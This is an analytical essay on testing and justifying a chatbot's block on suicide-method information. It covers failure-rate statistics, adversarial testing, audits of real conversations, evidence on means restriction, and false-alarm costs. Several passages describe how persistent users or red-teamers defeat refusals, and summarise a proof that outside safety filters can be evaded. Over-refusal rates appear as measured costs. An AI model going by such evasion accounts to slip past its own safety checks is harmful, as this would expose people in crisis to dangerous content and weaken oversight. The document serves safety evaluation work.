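In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change significantly, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect.

For a product with 100 million weekly users, the estimate implies 150,000 people a week. Suppose each has one conversation in which the block might be needed. A failure rate of 0.3%, which a clean test of 1,000 conversations cannot rule out, would let method information through to 450 people a week. A rate of one in a million, which would take three million clean conversations to establish, would still let it through to about eight people a year. Many of the 150,000 never ask about methods, which should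 make the real numbers lower, but people who return every day have far more than one conversation, which would raise them.

### People who keep trying

These calculations assume people are drawn at random, but someone determined to get method information keeps asking until they get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time. The real chance could be much lower, because a check that catches one form of the request may catch all the others. It could also be higher, because people learn from each refusal. For this reason, *Limits of Statistical Assurance* warns against treating repeated attempts as independent trials.

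A persistent person may try many times, so testers can run each scenario repeatedly and report the share of scenarios in which method information got through at least once. Anthropic and Google score some of their evaluations in a similar way, counting a challenge as solved if any one of up to 30 attempts succeeds.

In adversarial testing, skilled people or models try to make the system fail. A single success disproves "never" and gives the engineers a failure to fix. Testers can then check whether the fix works on more than that one example. Recording how long they needed to succeed also gives a rough idea of how much effort a failure takes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn test of this kind in which the simulated attackers adapt and escalate. OpenAI reports the worst case instead of the average, and the worst case is a better guide to what a determined person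 could achieve.

Adversarial testing cannot measure the failure rate for ordinary users, because the testers choose their messages to cause failures. It also cannot show that a block is impossible to defeat. If fifty experts try for a month and fail, other people might still succeed, or the same experts might with more time.

The result also depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. *Beyond Simulations* ran two published sets of adversarial material about suicide and self-harm on the same three GPT-5 models. On the first set, which used fixed multi-turn scripts, at least 98.9% of replies were safe. On the second, between 12% and 44% of first replies were harmful. The two sets defined harm differently, which may explain part of the gap. Developers may also have trained newer models on scripts that were already public. A company could have made its model look nearly perfect by choosing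 the first set.

### A proof about outside filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety in every case. A hard block is such a filter, so their result bears directly on it.

Their main theorem, which is about input checks, shows that there can be a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no check running much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that take little computing to create but a great deal to solve. The model has enough computing power to solve puzzles that the faster check cannot.

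A second theorem extends the result to output checks, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. For any model, there can be a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient check can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the check uses more computing than the model does.

Both theorems show that such models can exist, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also concede that output checks are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

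Most method information is probably relatively easy to recognise. A reply can help someone carry out suicide only if that person can understand it, and a clinician reading the same reply would usually recognise it as method information. Replies such as a shop's closing time are harder, because a check that reads only the reply could not recognise the danger even with unlimited computing power.

The theorems therefore mean that no outside check can be guaranteed to stop all harmful output from every model. They do not show how often a particular check will miss suicide-method information, or that the main model would do better alone. Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, but this does not justify relying on the main model alone, because that model also offers no guarantee and an outside check that stops most of its failures is still useful.

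### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers who build aircraft software faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Aviation authorities wanted failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no one could run a test long enough to show that software met that standard.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such a test would take. Its example is a flight control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

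The two NASA researchers also considered whether engineers could repair each fault they found and predict the final version's reliability from the trend. When they applied this method to data from six programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. An AI company that repairs every failure its testers find is improving its product, but it can't assume that the failure rate will keep falling to one in a billion.

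Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could test that assumption at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a company that multiplies the failure rate of its main model by the miss rate of its output check, because the multiplication assumes that the two fail independently.

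They also noted that even more testing is needed when the failure rate changes over time, because engineers have to put the system into the state it would be in at each stage of a flight. For a chatbot, this means starting tests from realistic conversations that are already 50, 200 or 1,000 messages long. Anthropic does something similar when it has new models continue real conversations.

Companies can test chatbots much faster than real time, which is an advantage over testing aircraft. Butler and Finelli found that such speed makes testing feasible for a slow system. A person in distress may send one message a minute, while a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Three million conversations, each with 300 exchanges of 300 words, would contain 270 billion words. At an assumed price of $10 per million words, generating them would cost $2.7 million, which a large AI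 company could afford.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, raised similar doubts about extreme reliability. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the marking of results could be trusted. How much three million simulated conversations can show about a block depends on how realistic the simulated users are and how accurate the automated judge is.

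They originally advised that society could refuse to use such a system, use it with limited confidence, or set a less demanding target and openly decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They did not think that one numerical limit applied to every system. In their view, a useful claim gives both a failure rate and a degree of confidence in it. For example, a court-appointed monitor could test the claim that "fewer than one in 10,000 high-risk conversations fail, with 95% confidence" by running 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one conversation failed, the monitor would need about 47,000 in total.

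### Making the claim smaller

Engineers can also design a system so that less of it depends on statistics. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that reliability analysis is practical only if a system has few parts and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A separate check that reads only the reply fits this advice well. The company can divide the claim that the block works into four smaller ones:

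| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the conversation can switch the check off | Inspection of the code and of what data the check receives |
| The same reply always gets the same verdict | Inspection, plus repeated runs on stored replies |
| A fault leads to withholding the reply | Deliberately causing faults |
| The check rarely misses method information | Statistical testing |

Only the last claim depends on sampling, and it is the only one that a long conversation can affect.

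Suppose the target is one leak in a million high-risk conversations. Testing the whole product would take three million conversations without a leak. A company could instead test the main model and the check separately. It could run 3,000 conversations without a leak to show that the main model alone fails in fewer than one in 1,000, then show that the check blocks all of 3,000 dangerous replies, which puts the same limit on its failure rate. If the two fail independently, multiplying the limits gives one in a million.

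But the 3,000 dangerous replies have to be real failures of the main model. If it fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, collecting them would take three million conversations, which cancels the saving.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* suggests a possible way to measure rare failures with less testing. The method makes a rare failure more common in a test version of a model, measures the rate there, and uses it to estimate the rate in the original. A company could also use a deliberately weakened model, under strict security, to produce dangerous replies for testing its check. But those replies might be blunter than real failures and so easier to catch.

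### Forecasting failures that no one has observed

A test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves out how likely the model was to give an unsafe answer. A model may refuse a question every time in a test and still have a small chance of answering it, and that chance may be much larger for some questions than for others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in much larger groups of questions.

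They first measure the probability *p* that each test question produces the unwanted answer. In most experiments, they calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, so they don't need to wait for a failure. They then convert *p* for each of the ten riskiest questions into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest questions, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line and extend it.

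Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the unwanted answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. On this line, the riskiest question in 100,000 would have about a 1.7% chance. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly show no failures, but based on the forecast, the company should expect some in wider use.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a large error in a safety claim, but the forecast is still more informative than a report of no failures.

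The forecasts assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and that people do not change their questions in response to refusals. Someone in a crisis who keeps rewording a request breaks the second assumption. The experiments also used single questions, none of them about suicide, so a company would have to show that the method works for long conversations before relying on it.

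A similar idea might work for an output check. Suppose a check blocks all 1,000 dangerous replies in a test. If the ten lowest scores are only just above the blocking threshold, a larger set would probably include some misses, though these should be rarer if all ten scores are far above it. This method would not reveal completely unfamiliar kinds of dangerous replies, which might score near zero.

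### Causing faults on purpose

Testing whether a block is fail-safe is easier than measuring how often it misses. Engineers can shut down the classifier, slow it down too much, make it return an unreadable score, or overload it with traffic, and confirm each time that the user gets the fixed message and no part of the draft reply. They should also test combinations of faults, and faults that begin halfway through a reply. Microsoft's filter would fail this test with its default settings.

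The same approach can confirm that the check is running in the live product. The company could choose a harmless nonsense phrase that the check must always block, then regularly have a test account produce it. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless standard file in the same way. The test would show if someone had switched the check off by mistake or if an app was bypassing it. An outside auditor could run it without handling any method information. It would not test whether the check recognises real method information.

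### Testing again after every update

A test record without failures applies only to the version of the system that was tested. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 98.7% for GPT-5.4 to 95.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the share of unacceptable replies roughly tripled. OpenAI said that the declines in most categories were not statistically significant, and this one may have been due to chance. But even three million conversations with GPT-5.4 without a failure would not have shown whether GPT-5.5 was worse.

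Repeating the whole test for every update would be expensive, so companies also replay stored conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. This tests the new model on a realistic mix of conversations instead of only hard ones. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The results also don't reflect its other safeguards.

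### Auditing real conversations

Real users will write things that nobody anticipated, however good the tests are. *Beyond Simulations*, published in January 2026, is one of the few studies to measure failures in real use. It audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, the purpose-built mental health chatbot, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to the use of their data.

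An AI judge checked every conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Two clinical psychologists reviewed each conversation that the judge flagged but Ash's risk classifier had not, and a third decided when they disagreed. They looked for conversations that involved a risk but in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot had offered crisis resources.

| | September | December |
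|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures concerned self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user had used only an ambiguous abbreviation in the last message. In the other two, Ash gave no helpline number, though it had urged one person to contact someone and had helped the other calm down. Three failures in 800 flagged conversations is a rate of 0.38%.

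That rate is a lower bound, mainly because the psychologists reviewed only conversations that the AI judge had flagged. If both the judge and Ash's safeguards missed a risk, nobody would have found it. In December, the judge also had to flag a conversation in at least three of its four readings, compared with one in September. This stricter standard may partly explain the absence of failures in December.

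Suppose the psychologists had also read 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and found no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations (about 58) could still have been failures, compared with the three that the audit found.

The rate also looks lower because the 800 flagged conversations in its denominator include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is three in 536, or about 0.56%, and it would be even higher if some of the classifier's detections were false alarms.

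Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team published the audit's procedure and most of the counts needed to check its conclusions, so outside readers can recalculate the rate, as above. But the company had an interest in a good result, and an independent team might have reviewed a random sample of the unflagged conversations or used a less generous term than "edge cases" for the three failures. Ash's users had also chosen a mental health product, so they may write more openly about their feelings than people using a general chatbot.

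The audit gives no miss rate for a block on method information. But a company could use the same procedure to find one, by having a slower, more careful judge, backed by clinicians, examine replies that the check had already released.

The company would need one sample of users flagged by a classifier and a random sample of everyone else. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample alone would have to include two million weekly users to contain 3,000 who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier could find such people much more efficiently, but its sample would leave out at-risk users it failed to flag.

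Complaints and lawsuits, such as the 33 suits in the San Francisco proceeding, can alert a company to failures that its tests missed. But counting them would not show how often those failures happen, because some of the people who received method information may never have told anyone. Regulators likewise advise drug companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

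## Does withholding method information save lives, and what do false alarms cost?

Even a block that passes every test and audit is worth having only if withholding method information prevents deaths and that benefit outweighs the harm to people denied a harmless reply.

Withholding method information may save lives because many suicidal crises are short. A person who has a method within reach during a crisis is more likely to attempt suicide and more likely to die. Having a method within reach includes knowing what to do, so someone who cannot get the details may live until the crisis passes. Researchers have studied the length of crises and physical access to methods for decades, but they know much less about the effect of access to information.

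### How long a crisis lasts

*The duration of the suicidal process* (2009) reports interviews with 82 patients in Austria within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half said they had first thought of suicide in that crisis ten minutes or less before the attempt. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger sample in Japan, where 1,358 of 2,274 people who needed emergency treatment after an attempt (60%) had begun to think about suicide that same day. *When?*, by Harvard's Means Matter, cites a study of people who had nearly died in an attempt. In that study, 24% said they had decided less than five minutes beforehand, and another 47% said an hour or less.

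All three studies relied on survivors, who may differ from people who die. The Austrian patients whose crises had lasted longer also had a stronger intent to die. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that people who die by suicide have planned for weeks, months or even years, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* describes some deaths that follow an argument within minutes and others that follow long, secret preparation.

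Blocking method information is most likely to help people who lack the details when a crisis begins and would not find them before it ends, but nobody knows how many people that is. A block can do little for someone who acts within ten minutes on what they already know, and it may do little for someone who plans for months and has time to look elsewhere.

A physical barrier is still there during the next crisis, but method information can't be taken back once a person has learned it. Someone who gets it from a chatbot while calm in January may still remember it during a crisis in April, so a block has to work in calm conversations as well as desperate ones.

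### What limiting access has achieved

In *Suicide prevention strategies revisited* (Zalsman et al., 2016), 18 experts from 13 European countries assessed ten years of research on suicide prevention and concluded that the evidence for limiting access to methods had become stronger. At sites where many people had died by suicide, restricting access reduced deaths by 86% (plausible range 79% to 91%).

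*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. One of the few high-quality reviews pooled 12 studies of restrictions at particular sites and found that deaths there fell by 91% (range 73% to 97%). In the better studies of several countries' bans on certain highly dangerous products, deaths involving those products fell by 28% to 61%, and suicides by all methods fell by 7% to 45%. The fall in total suicides matters more, because it would not have happened if everyone had switched to another method.

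Some people do switch methods when one is restricted. Lim and colleagues (2021), in a systematic review of restrictions on dangerous substances, cite a finding that deaths fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% at unprotected ones, with deaths by that method falling by 28% overall. In the 13 countries in their review that had made one common hazard safer, deaths by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed about the same in three. Steeg and colleagues read the increases as evidence of switching, whereas Lim and colleagues think they probably reflect trends already under way. Both readings are compatible with many people not switching.

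Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, including the one by Zalsman and colleagues, mainly because of missing protocols and incomplete lists of excluded studies. Most of the underlying studies compared deaths before and after a change, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the fall. Even so, a 91% reduction is hard to attribute entirely to coincidence.

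The findings also suggest that a block on one chatbot would have a much smaller effect. Full barriers worked better than partial ones, and bans worked better than rules requiring a licence. A block on one chatbot is only partial, because other chatbots, websites and books remain available. It also restricts only knowledge, while a physical barrier can stop even someone who knows what they intend to do.

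### When method information spreads

News coverage provides the best evidence that information about methods can affect deaths. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports, usually over about a month:

| Type of report | Studies | Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
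|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | 11 | Suicides by the same method | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| One more article on suicide in general | 5 | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

The larger rise in deaths by the same method suggests that reports influence which method people use. But most readers probably already knew about the method, and may have been imitating someone they admired rather than acting on new information. A chatbot's answer doesn't involve a celebrity, though it may be far more detailed than a news report. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also excluded reports on newly emerging methods, where information might matter most. They left out studies of online searches because these don't separate people looking for help from people looking for methods.

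A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* examined a source closer to a chatbot's answer, a best-selling book that recommended two methods. In the year the book came out, US deaths by those methods rose by 30.8% and 5.4%, a combined increase of 274. The total number of suicides did not change, which suggests that the book mainly affected how people died. However, about 30,000 people a year died by suicide at the time, so an extra 274 deaths would have been less than 1% of the total, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

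The closest evidence to a trial of withholding method information comes from guidelines for journalists. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that the share of articles following the advice not to describe the method rose by about a third after guidelines came out. Only three studies measured deaths. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, so the most relevant policy has no clearly demonstrated effect on deaths. Guidelines are usually voluntary and many journalists still describe methods, which may help explain the weak result.

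Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined official records for 544 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK between 2014 and 2016, and found that 68 (13%) had searched online for information about methods. Of these, 21 died by a method they had looked up and 12 by a different one, while the records for the other 35 did not include what they had searched for. The true number was probably higher, because in many cases nobody had examined the young person's devices or the records contained nothing about online activity.

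The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened if the searches had failed. Roughly 23 young people a year had searched before they died. Rodway and colleagues write that searching "accounted for" these deaths, but some of these young people would probably have died anyway. Using population data from Canada, *The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations* found that increases in certain searches came one to three months before small increases in suicides. The link was weak, and the data could not show whether the people searching were the people who died.

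### What a chatbot adds to a web search

An obvious objection to a block is that people can find the same facts with a search engine. Research for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, partly supports this objection. The researchers entered queries about self-injury into five major search engines and analysed more than 37,000 results. Of these, 22% led in one click to material that glorified or gave instructions for self-injury, suicide or eating disorders. That category is much broader than method information, and the researchers were looking for harmful material, so ordinary searches would produce less of it.

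Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material* says that search companies should act on illegal suicide material they know about, for example by ranking it lower or removing it from results, and should provide crisis information. A chatbot block achieves more when method information is also harder to find by searching.

Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can also tailor an answer to what a person has said about their life and respond to follow-up questions. Someone who is confused or hesitant may stop reading a web page. A chatbot that resolves the confusion may remove a pause in which the person would have changed their mind.

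A user's trust in the chatbot may matter even more. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* notes that chatbots are always available, conversational and seemingly empathetic, and warns that their tendency to agree with users is especially risky when the subject is suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz add that chatbots seem private and nonjudgemental. After months of confiding in a chatbot, a person might take its answer as approval. That trust could also make them more willing to call a friend if the chatbot suggests it.

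These differences make it plausible that method information from a chatbot is more dangerous than the same facts on a website. No one has tested this by comparing what happens to people who get the information from each source.

No published study appears to have measured suicide attempts or deaths after a chatbot began blocking method information. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world effect of chatbots on suicide risk among young people "remains unknown", and call for studies that follow young people over time. The claim that a block saves lives is therefore an inference from strong evidence about physical access to methods and weaker evidence about published information.

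Even a good study might miss a real benefit. Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide each year, and a block would prevent 20 of those deaths. Chance typically moves a yearly count of 1,000 up or down by about 30, so a fall of 20 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A company could introduce the block in some regions before others and compare hospital-treated attempts between them, since these are more common than deaths. That would improve the chance of detecting an effect, and every region would eventually get the block.

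Even uncertain evidence that withholding method information saves lives can justify withholding it, because most people lose very little when a chatbot does not provide it. The same evidence is a much weaker reason to block harmless conversation, so the case for a block depends on how well it avoids doing that.

### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a check catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. In a million messages, the results would be:

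| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal thinking | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| No such signs | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

Only 495 of the 10,490 flags are right, or 4.7%, because harmless messages are so much more common.

In general, if *p* is the share of messages with signs of suicidal thinking, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then

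share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every suicidal message would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate *f* from 1% to 0.1% would make 33% of flags correct, and *f* would have to fall to about 0.05% before half were correct. OpenAI makes the same point when it compares its own measurements to screening for a rare disease. It accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss too many of the conversations it needs to find.

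These numbers do not apply directly to a hard block, which checks replies for method information instead of checking messages for suicidal thinking. Most people who express suicidal thoughts are not asking about methods, and trained refusal already stops many dangerous replies. The block is therefore looking for something rarer, so all else equal, a larger share of its flags will be wrong. But practical instructions should be easier to distinguish from ordinary replies than despair is from sadness, exhaustion or a joke.

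Suppose 20 of a million replies contain method information and the check catches 19. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about 10,000 harmless replies, and only 0.2% of its blocks would be correct. If it wrongly blocked one in 100,000, it would block about ten harmless replies, and 66% of its blocks would be correct. To be usable, the check needs a false-alarm rate much closer to one in 100,000 than to 1%.

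An average over all replies can also hide a higher rate of false alarms in conversations about suicide. Suppose that 2,000 of the million replies discuss suicide harmlessly, and that the check wrongly blocks 1% of those and none of the others. The overall rate is only one in 50,000. But if someone is due to receive 100 such replies, perhaps while grieving or talking about their own despair, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be blocked. A company should therefore report false alarms separately for conversations about suicide.

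### Why a banner can be wrong more often

With the 1% false-alarm rate in the table, there are about 20 wrong flags for every correct one. Acting on a flag makes sense if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Here *q* is the chance that the flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and *C* the harm of acting on a wrong one. When *q* is 4.7%, the benefit has to be about 20 times the harm.

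A helpline banner easily meets this condition because the user still gets the reply, so *C* is close to zero. A block removes the reply, so *C* depends on the user. A student may lose a few minutes, while someone in crisis may feel rejected and stop asking for help.

*B* includes the chance of saving a life, which supporters of a block can argue makes it enormous, but that chance may be very small for any single block. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most correct blocks would therefore involve someone who would have lived anyway.

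Suppose one correct block in 1,000 prevents a death. At 20 wrong blocks for each correct one, a company would withhold about 20,000 harmless replies for every life saved. Many people would accept that if the wrongly blocked users were only inconvenienced, but they might not if a few of those users were suicidal and the block made their crisis worse. A more precise check, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, would avoid much of this problem because the earlier example would then have about one wrong block for every two correct ones.

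### Who loses a harmless reply

A false alarm occurs when the system blocks a response that doesn't need to include method information. For example, it might block a response to a psychologist who asks how to discuss a safety plan with a patient, a researcher who wants a summary of trends in suicide rates, or a novelist writing about the days after a character's death. It might also block a response to a bereaved mother who wants to know what happens at an inquest, or to a man in despair who just wants to describe his evening.

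If a doctor needs method information and the block withholds it, the block has worked as intended. A more accurate classifier would therefore not help that doctor, though it would help the other people in these examples.

In Anthropic's tests on harmless single messages, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of them, while Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 refused none. The later Fable 5.1, tested with the Claude.ai system prompt, refused 0.45%.

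These low rates are weak evidence about the hardest cases, because Anthropic gave refusal rates only for clearly harmless messages. It wrote the test messages and put those with unclear intent, including fiction, some research and indirect expressions of distress, in a separate group. Messages from the novelist and the man in despair might well belong in that group.

Other systems have done much worse. Phi-4-mini refused up to 28% of posts in the study by Goel and colleagues, and the cautious check that Lyu and colleagues built blocked 16% of replies to borderline health prompts. The prompts differed too much to compare these figures directly with Anthropic's, but the results show that low refusal rates depend on careful design. None of these tests measured the false-alarm rate of an output check limited to method information in a live product.

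### Verified access for professionals

A company could exempt verified professionals from the block. It would check a clinician's licence or a researcher's employment outside the chat, then give that person's account different rules. This would be consistent with a hard block because nothing said in a conversation could unlock the information.

Doctors, nurses and researchers can be suicidal too, and verifying their jobs would not reveal it. A relative might also use their account. It would be safer to offer the exemption only through a hospital or university system, rather than on personal accounts, and to record its use. The system could also suspend the exemption if the user showed signs of suicide risk. Even then, the company would have a version of its product that can provide method information, and it would have to protect that version from theft and misuse.

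Giving clinicians verified access to method information may not bring enough benefit to justify it. They already have colleagues, professional references and specialist advice services, and much of their suicide prevention work does not require a chatbot to describe methods. Verified access makes most sense for narrow tasks, such as testing the block or reviewing records that contain method information. A company could start with those tasks and extend access only if professionals showed that the block was preventing useful work.

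Verification would not help the bereaved mother or the man who wanted to talk, and most novelists have no licence to show. These users need a check that rarely blocks harmless replies and a considerate message when it does. The message could include a button for reporting a mistake, which would send the withheld reply to a trained reviewer without releasing it to the user. Many people would leave without reporting a false alarm, but the reports that did arrive would give the company real examples for improving the check.
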